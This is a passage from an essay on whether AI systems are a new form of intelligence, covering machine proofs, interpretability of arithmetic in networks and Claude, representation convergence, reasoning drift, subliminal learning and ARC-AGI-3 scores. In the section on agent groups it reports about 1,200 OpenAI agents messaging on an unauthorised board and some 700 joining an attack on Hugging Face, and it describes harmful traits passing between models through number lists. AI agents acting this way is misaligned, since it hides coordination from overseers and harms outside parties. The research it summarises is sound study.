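Long proofs can't always be compressed. Suppose a rule could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then try every possible proof up to that limit to decide whether a statement was provable. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements, so no such rule exists. Some short theorems must therefore have only enormously long proofs, at least within a given set of axioms.

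This comes close to the example Dennett wanted, since a person could understand such a theorem but not live long enough to read its proof. Some of these proofs would be too long for any machine as well. Others might be short enough for a machine but too long for a person, though the machine's only advantage would then be speed and memory. Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about are like this.

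### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have accepted proofs that nobody could check by hand. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by showing that every map contains at least one arrangement of regions from a finite list. For each arrangement, a computer checked that if a map containing it needed five colours, a smaller map would need five as well. There could then be no smallest map that needed five colours, so no such map could exist.

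The list was too long to check by hand. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes how confidence in the proof grew over the years and became nearly universal after mathematicians produced a simpler one, which still needed a computer. But people devised the strategy and used the computer only to check the list, and anyone can understand why that check is enough.

The Kepler conjecture says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to check the proof by computer. The Indian Express reports that this took about 20 years of human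 work and produced around 500,000 lines.

The referees couldn't fully check Hales's proof, but Hales knew how it was supposed to work. Alpöge released a proof that he himself did not fully understand, which is new. This shows that a machine can now produce a valid proof before any person has understood it, but not that the proof contains ideas people can't understand.

The length of the code also doesn't suggest that its ideas are foreign to people. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need 18 working years to finish, yet number theorists have studied and taught Wiles's proof since the 1990s. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of human mathematics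 into some 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, Alpöge's original code would correspond to about 8,100 pages.

### A different intelligence or bad writing

Mathematicians who try to read machine-written proofs often complain about them. In August 2026 Youness Lamzouri gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours because he found it too complicated, and said that it wasn't human, according to Superinteressante. But two hours is not long to spend on a research paper. Radziwiłł thought OpenAI's papers on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis were so badly written that any journal would reject them at once. He could reduce the argument to half a page, so the difficulty he had was clearly with the presentation.

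Such bad writing has an ordinary explanation. Lean accepts any valid proof, however confusing, so a model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts is not rewarded for leaving out detours or pointing out what matters. Human authors usually know which steps are important because they have spent months finding out what fails. Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra" and says a machine's proof can be entirely correct without it.

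Some of the difficulty also comes from breadth. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof drew on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, thought it contained practically all the number theory of the last 50 years. People created that material, but hardly anyone has mastered all of it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that nobody fully understands some papers by 20 human authors, because each author understands only one part.

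People can also use AI to help them read the proofs. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI system to explain the new ideas in a machine-written paper and then fills in the details himself. Timothy Gowers asked ChatGPT to rewrite a wordy argument as a conventional paper. If explanations like these let people use the ideas on new problems, as grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's concepts, then the original proofs were hard to read but not impossible for people to follow.

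Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*). He added that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. If that work produced a short, well-written proof and good mathematicians still couldn't use its central idea after years of trying, bad writing would no longer explain the failure. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether they could never understand the idea or just hadn't yet found the right way to think about it.

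## How machines reach answers that people reach differently

A finished proof shows little about how its author found it, so researchers who want to know a machine's method study the inside of the network, its mistakes, and the text it writes while working.

### A network that adds with waves

Researchers understand one very small network almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

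The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the others, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right as well. The researchers then worked out how it did so:

1. The network places each number on a circle, using the cosine and sine of the angle w × a. Here a is the number, and w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how many times the 113 numbers wind round the circle.
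2. It combines the two numbers, a and b, with two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 lies at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. The identities give their sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which puts it at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score about 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

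With 113 numbers, one value of k isn't enough, because some wrong answers score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2. When the researchers removed the waves for these five values, the network did no better than guessing. When they removed all the other waves, it did slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

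Mathematicians have known the identities for centuries, but people do not add this way. Someone who adds hours by moving round a clock face uses one circle, not five turning at different speeds.

Other networks use related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating network that added numbers using images. Training settings can change the details of what a network learns, though *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the variants share one abstract algorithm.

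Multiplication on such a circle looked stranger than addition because it seemed to involve every possible wave at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the network with waves suited to addition. Using waves suited to multiplication, the paper found that the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. A method can therefore look foreign just because researchers have not yet found the right way to describe it.

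### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else, and nobody gives it a procedure. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of Anthropic's research, states that such models "learn their own strategies to solve problems". In 2025 the company's researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They found two paths that run side by side:

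- **An approximate path** adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
- **An exact path** handles only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95.

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method for tracing these paths. It replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them, so the trace is an approximation. But the researchers also tested the trace by changing the model's internal representations. They found that the pattern for "6 plus 9" also helps the model date a citation to volume 36 of a journal, by adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When they replaced it with the pattern for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998.

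People use both parts of this method. Many estimate a sum before working it out, and most know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. The model is unusual in doing both at once and never carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting the right number.

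A model's account of its own method is weak evidence that it works as people do. But people also misdescribe how they think. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give the example of choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they did not make. A mismatch between Claude's account of its method and the method it used therefore doesn't, by itself, distinguish Claude from a person.

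Anthropic has since studied arithmetic in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, first 9 and then 7 appeared in its internal representations but not in its text. A person would go through the same two steps. The experiment tracked the result of each step but not how the model calculated it, so it doesn't show whether the newer model still adds along two paths.

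### Do all networks come to represent the world alike?

If Claude and a person pass through the same steps, this could be because any good learner comes to represent the world in much the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality.

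"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using photographs with captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others whose internal representations in the image model were most similar to its own. They did the same for the captions in the language model. The score is the share of the ten that appear in both lists, so three matches give 0.3. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

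Two research groups have since found weaknesses in the evidence:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance, because they have more numbers and more layers to compare. They shuffled the pairs so that each caption belonged to the wrong photograph, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Models still tended to agree on which items were neighbours, but the apparent convergence in their overall arrangement largely disappeared.
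- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that models agreed partly because the original collection had only 1,024 pairs, which offered few alternatives. In a collection of 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An image model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with others of the same make. The models still agreed on broad categories. The rise in agreement with more capable language models also levelled off among recent ones.

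Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove signs of overall convergence, so the question remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structure inside two systems doesn't prove that they represent the same thing.

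Even if networks are converging with one another, they may not be converging with people. The most direct evidence that they are converging with people comes from comparisons with human perception and brain activity. Huh and colleagues report that models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them. They also cite studies in which image networks' internal representations resembled activity in the visual parts of the brain.

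In a typical study of this kind, researchers record people's brain activity while they look at pictures or read. The researchers then test how well a formula can predict the recordings from a network's internal representations. The formula may have thousands of adjustable weights, so it can fit well even if the network isn't very brain-like. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can also change which network looks most like a brain.

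*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states a prediction that would be a better test. If networks and brains share one representation of reality, whatever makes networks more like each other should also make them more like brains.

Any convergence with people could also come from human influence. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and, as Huh and colleagues note, researchers often try to build systems that resemble humans. Human influence can't be the whole explanation, since AlphaZero arrived at familiar chess concepts without human games. But because it may play a part, similarity among today's networks doesn't show that every intelligence would have to resemble ours.

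### A workspace inside Claude

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run outside awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. People can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported something similar in Claude.

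They looked for internal representations that Claude was ready to put into words. For each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in that layer affects the final layer, from which the model chooses its next token:

J = the average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the layer being studied)

The researchers took this average across a thousand texts to separate the model's general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one sentence. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J and translating the result into tokens gives a ranked list of words the model might use, now or later. The researchers call these representations the J-space.

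Researchers selected the J-space, a set of Claude's internal representations, only because its contents could be put into words, but they found that Claude also reasons with it. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language it was reading, Claude answered French. It also gave "bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the country's old currency. But it continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

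People also have automatic skills that don't depend on conscious thought, so this is good evidence that the model and people are organised in a similar way. The workspace developed during training without anyone designing it. It might be useful to any system that has to combine many skills, or the model might have acquired it by learning from text written by people who have one.

Dehaene and Naccache list several differences between Claude and the brain. Information circulates in the brain's workspace, but it passes through Claude's layers only once for each token. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts at a time, though many of them belong to the same idea, and a later analysis found about six separate ideas. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory. It is also unclear whether information enters Claude's workspace as abruptly as it enters the brain's.

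The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited their comments, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They are well placed to judge the resemblance, but they have an interest in seeing their theory confirmed. *J-Space*, a walk-through of the method, reproduced a small example on an openly available model. It also states that the finding does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

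The method probably also makes Claude look more human than it is, because it describes the J-space only in tokens, most of which come from human language. If Claude used a concept people have no word for, the method could miss it or show it as a mixture of familiar words. The J-space also accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activity, so most of what happens in the model lies outside it.

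### Mistakes that people would not make

Two systems that use the same method should tend to fail on the same problems. In 2020 the vision researchers Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann tested this by asking people and networks to recognise objects in pictures. They had to allow for agreement by chance. If a person and a network are each right 80 per cent of the time, chance alone makes both right on 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. The researchers therefore used this measure:

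κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ would be 0.5 if the person and the network agreed on 84 per cent of the pictures, and about 0 if their mistakes were unrelated. The networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. Geirhos and other colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on far more pictures were closer to people, though a substantial gap remained.

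Language models make unusual mistakes too. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13 per cent when they were unlikely ones. The procedure is the same for both, so a person who worked carefully through the letters would do about equally well on each. GPT-4 seems to have relied partly on its skill at predicting text. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did much better overall but still did worse on unlikely messages.

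When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to join the first letters of several words, it wrote the letters one after another without forming an internal representation of the word they spelled. It got the ending wrong about one time in ten. A person would usually recognise the word halfway through.

These mistakes suggest that machines use different methods from people, as do KataGo's failure to protect its rings and a network's misclassification of a faintly altered photograph. But a mistake rarely reveals the method, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. Differences in vision or training can also lead to different mistakes, as they can between two people.

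### Chains of thought that drift from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can also change the words a model uses to reason. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese, though bilingual people do that too. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give stranger examples, such as the isolated phrase "Ear illusions", which an evaluation found in GPT-5's reasoning. They also cite a 2025 study in which removing unreadable passages from models' reasoning made the answers considerably worse, so the passages probably had some use.

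Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by having them copy worked solutions. To measure readability, they showed other language models part of a chain of thought and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. A negative score means that reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow than copying did.

| Model | Correct before training (%) | Correct after reinforcement learning (%) | Readability compared with copying |
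|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 23 | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3 | 12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61 | 79 | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and its wording hardly drifted, while Llama and Gemma had more to learn and their wording did drift. Separately trained copies of Llama, and likewise of Gemma, also became worse at following each other's reasoning, so each copy had apparently drifted in its own direction. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Their results fit this conclusion, but they tested only three models on one set of problems, and the readers were other small models rather than people.

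They also prove that limiting drift must limit how well a model can perform. Their proof depends on a broad definition of drift:

drift = the average over questions of Σ P(text) × log(P(text) ÷ M(text))

P is the probability that a person would write a particular chain of thought and answer, M is the probability that the model would write it, and Σ sums over all possible texts. If people answer a question wrongly half the time and the model almost never does, M is close to zero for all those wrong answers. The drift is then large even if the model explains the right answer in plain English, so the proof doesn't show that more capable models must become harder to read.

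Strange wording is also weak evidence of a strange method. Sullivan and Koller quote an example of the jargon users find in Claude's writing, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which just means that only owners can merge. People who work together closely develop similar shorthand. A model could express ordinary reasoning in shorthand of its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse when it gave an ordinary account of an unusual way of adding.

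### When a different method is a different form of intelligence

People also differ in their methods. Someone trained on an abacus may add by picturing beads moving, while someone else recites the steps they learned at school. Nobody thinks the two have different forms of intelligence, because both methods do the same limited task and either person could learn the other's.

A new method would count as a new form of intelligence only if it worked on many kinds of problem and was the reason the machine succeeds where people fail, or fails where they succeed. The case would be stronger if people couldn't adopt the method even after someone explained it to them.

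Adding with waves doesn't meet this standard because the method is narrow, people can understand it completely, and anyone could get the same answers by ordinary addition. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 falls short for the same reasons. KataGo comes closer because its way of judging positions seems to produce both its superhuman play and its blindness to rings, but that method works only in Go.

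Language models have the necessary breadth. Much of what researchers have deciphered inside them looks familiar, such as intermediate steps in a calculation or the name of a language, but methods that look for familiar concepts are more likely to find them. To show that a language model had a new form of intelligence, researchers would have to find a general method that people don't use and show that the model's new results depend on it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a natural place to look. Alpöge's account records that Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, but not what happened inside the model at the time.

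## Different strengths and weaknesses, and whether a new mix is a new form

Researchers haven't found a general method inside language models that people lack, but a machine could also differ from people in its mix of abilities. Nearly every machine has an unusual mix, so a mix counts as a new form of intelligence only if it is broad and lasts beyond the current models. Strengths that come from being software are the most likely to last.

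### Copies that learn together

A language model's parameters are a list of numbers, so an engineer can copy the model exactly. The engineer can also copy it halfway through a task, with everything it has read so far, and let a hundred copies continue in different directions, which no company can do with an employee.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that copying may make digital intelligence a better form of intelligence than ours. His main reason is that identical networks can pool what they learn:

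1. Each copy starts with the same parameters and studies different data.
2. Each copy works out how it would change every parameter.
3. The copies average their proposed changes.
4. Every copy makes the same average change, so they all stay identical and each benefits from all the data.

Brains can't copy learned changes from one to another because no two have the same connections, so a change that helps one brain wouldn't help another. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for a system whose knowledge works only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware dies. People have to put their knowledge into words to share it, and he estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits.

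The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages. A network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, which would take about 1,300 years to say aloud. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of those bits are redundant and speakers can rely on much that the listener already knows.

Developers do train large models roughly as Hinton describes. But a single copy could process all the data, average the same proposed changes and end up with the same parameters. Pooling saves time, but it doesn't let the copies learn anything that a single copy couldn't learn given more time. Sharing what each copy learns is still a large advantage over human groups, which can't give each member everything the others have learned.

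Most of this sharing stops once a model goes into use. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while it talks to people, so what one copy learns in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless the developer later trains on it. Copies can still share what they learn by writing it down, as people do. According to Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a small Gemini model scored 37 out of 100 on a set of puzzle games, and 96 after receiving notes from a stronger model. This is the vendor's own claim, and because the games are public, the notes may have contained much of the solution.

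### A trait passed on through numbers

Models that began as copies of each other can also influence one another in a way that people can't. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a student, the same model without the instruction, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

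Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Hughes's news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student model's advice to someone who was tired of her husband. The researchers had filtered the training text, but the student still picked up the trait from a teacher model that gave harmful advice.

The trait generally failed to pass between models with different starting parameters, and a student that only read the lists in its prompt didn't acquire it, so the lists don't contain a code that any reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and its teacher start with the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. In another experiment, they trained a small network only to imitate outputs unrelated to digits, which its teacher had given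 for pictures of random noise. The network could then recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, though it had seen none in training.

The effect may be fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in openly available models. LoRA is a cheap way to adapt a model. It leaves each original table of parameters, W₀, unchanged and trains a small addition:

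W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

B and A are two narrow tables of new parameters, the rank r sets their width, and α controls the strength of the addition. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, the share peaked at 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and fell to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. They think a small addition can't capture the number patterns without also picking up the teacher's preference.

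The introductory instructions also mattered. During training, they identified the student as Qwen, the model's real name. When they identified it as ChatGPT in the test, it mentioned wolves at most 19.9 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues can't say whether the original results with OpenAI's models have the same explanation, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it adapts models for customers.

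In subliminal learning, a language model can pick up a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by a model with that preference. People also pick up accents and moods from each other without noticing, but they don't pick up such preferences from lists of numbers. This is a real difference between machines and people, but so far it is more of an accident than an ability, because it passes on traits that nobody chose and may stop working when the training method or the prompt changes.

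### Groups of agents and human organisations

Developers now run large groups of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on a group of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

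Agents can also divide work among themselves without instructions. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты новой модели Google Gemini 4 Argon прошли Minecraft* (2026), describes how Google placed four agents in a randomly generated world in the video game Minecraft and gave them no particular task. They split up the work and used the game's chat to share information and warn each other of danger. After 27 hours they killed the Ender Dragon, which counts as finishing the game. Experienced human players can finish it in under an hour, and groups of friends also chat and divide the work.

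People have long organised themselves on this scale. A 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, and large companies employ hundreds of thousands of people. In both examples the agents coordinated through messages, much as people do, rather than by pooling parameters.

What distinguishes a group of agents is that its members can be identical. A company can create a thousand of them in minutes, with no need to train each one. But identical members also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N copies each estimate a quantity, and their errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the N estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

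effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of a thousand copies of a model have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A human team of the same size may therefore have an advantage when a problem calls for different points of view.

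So far, groups of AI agents are mostly faster and cheaper versions of human organisations. The clearest exception is that a company can copy an agent along with its memory.

### Games that come without instructions

People often describe the uneven abilities of language models as a "jagged frontier", a phrase that became popular in 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* objects to pictures that show this shape growing inside a neat circle of human ability. Human ability is jagged too, and it looks smooth only because people use it as the standard.

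*ARC-AGI-3* was designed to expose a gap in machine ability. It consists of 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so the player has to learn by experimenting. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The claim that humans can solve every game means that, for each game, at least two out of ten members of the public completed all the levels. Six or more succeeded at many of the games, but a typical person may fail at others. The perfect human score is therefore a group result, while a machine has to play every game itself.

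The score for a level depends on how many moves the machine needs:

level score = (human moves ÷ machine moves)²

A machine that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. A cap limits the reward for using fewer moves than people. In the forum thread *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complained that these rules guarantee high human scores and low machine scores, partly because the human figure comes only from people who finished. The rules are harsh, but they can't explain why the best model scored only 0.5 per cent in March 2026. The test stops a machine after about five times the human number of moves, so a machine that finished every level just before that limit would still score about 4 per cent. The models must have left most levels unfinished.

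Six months later, the scores looked very different:

| Model (2026) | Score in the standard set-up (%) | Score with the developer's own memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | 38.3, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The two columns use different harnesses, which are programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the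 official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Memory clearly made a large difference for Astra too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's memory features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. People remember what they were thinking before their last move, so a test that removes this memory from a machine isn't a fair comparison with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, still thinks a truly general system should cope with the standard harness by choosing what to write in its notes. Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but not a harness built for the test.

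ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using its memory features, took fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra wrote itself compact notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction. These notes look more like notation a careful person might invent than like a foreign method.

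Comparing moves may be unfair to people, however. ARC Prize paid its testers for their time, plus five dollars for each game they finished, so they had no financial reason to save moves. The testers also had no scratch pad. Astra was far more expensive, though. Its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while a tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before the bonus.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. It did well on familiar game mechanics but scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on particular types of game, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. The comparison concerns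 Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much Astra relied on such training.

In July, Alberto wondered in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model could work on Erdős's problems yet fail at simple games that most people would solve. That mix of abilities was unlike a human's. By September much of the contrast had gone, so it is risky to define a form of intelligence by what models can't yet do. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so models may still be weak at open-ended tasks that the games don't test. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's result doesn't prove it has general intelligence.

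### How much data learning takes

Language models still need much more text than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on limited data, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek's base model trained on roughly 150,000 times as many tokens.

A child also learns by seeing, touching and moving. In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received from text. Much of what we see is repetitive, so the quantity may overstate its value. Evolution has also prepared the brain for learning, and nobody knows how to express that as a number of words. And the models learn more facts and languages than any child does, so the two aren't learning the same thing.

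Even so, learning during training differs from learning afterwards. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but only after extremely long training. On Chollet's definition, that earlier experience counts against it. Someone who only needs a new game learned quickly can ignore the training, but it matters when judging whether Astra is a better learner than people.

### SuperARC and prediction without a human yardstick

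Chollet uses people as the reference, but Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues wanted a test that doesn't. Their test, SuperARC, measures intelligence as the ability to find the short rule behind some data and use it to predict what comes next. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil compares this to how science reduced long lists of planetary positions to a few laws.

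"Start with 2 and keep doubling" is a short description of the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. A program that only prints those five numbers reproduces the sequence but doesn't contain the rule, so it can't predict the sixth. The SuperARC test has models continue sequences and write programs that generate them, and it gives more credit for a real rule than for a copy.

Like Legg and Hutter, Zenil's team can only approximate the length of the shortest description. For short sequences, it runs an enormous number of tiny programs and counts how often each sequence appears:

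estimated complexity = −log₂(share of the finished programs that print the sequence)

A sequence's estimated complexity is about 10 bits if one program in 1,000 prints it, and about 20 bits if only one in a million does. The estimate is based on the idea that random processes produce simple things more often than complicated ones.

The team found that some newer language models did worse than their predecessors. Zenil suspects that developers improve the models for tests based on human intelligence and neglect other abilities. His team's own method, which combines neural networks with a search for short programs, beat the language models in a small demonstration on strings of zeros and ones.

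That demonstration favoured the team's method, because the method rests on the same theory as the test. The scores also depend on the programming language, as Legg and Hutter's do, especially for short sequences. A low score doesn't show a weakness that people lack, because Zenil's standard for superintelligence is flawless abstraction and prediction, which by his own definition people can't reach. The failures would count as a machine weakness in a new mix of abilities only if they involved sequences that people can predict.

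The published results also predate Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs. Zenil has moved some way towards the view that more data and pattern matching can produce general intelligence. He adds that the systems now solving hard mathematical problems are no longer pure language models, because they work with programs that follow explicit logical rules.

### Do models have a general intelligence factor?

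In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain why people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Statisticians can express the idea in a simple model:

score of person i on test j = (weight of test j × g of person i) + everything else

If g explains much of the variation in scores, we can learn a good deal about a person's abilities from one number. Researchers have applied the same statistical methods to language models, treating each model as a person taking the tests.

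*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. It found three factors, which it called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that the models have more than one underlying ability. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests. It found that models scoring higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and identified a strong general factor as well as a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, though further increases in size helped less.

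The two findings are compatible, because three factors can be correlated and so share a general one. Later work mostly supports a dominant factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single number accounted for most of the differences between models on standard tests. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported a second pattern besides the general one and called it "Claudiness", because Claude models were strong at acting as agents but comparatively weak at mathematics and tasks with images.

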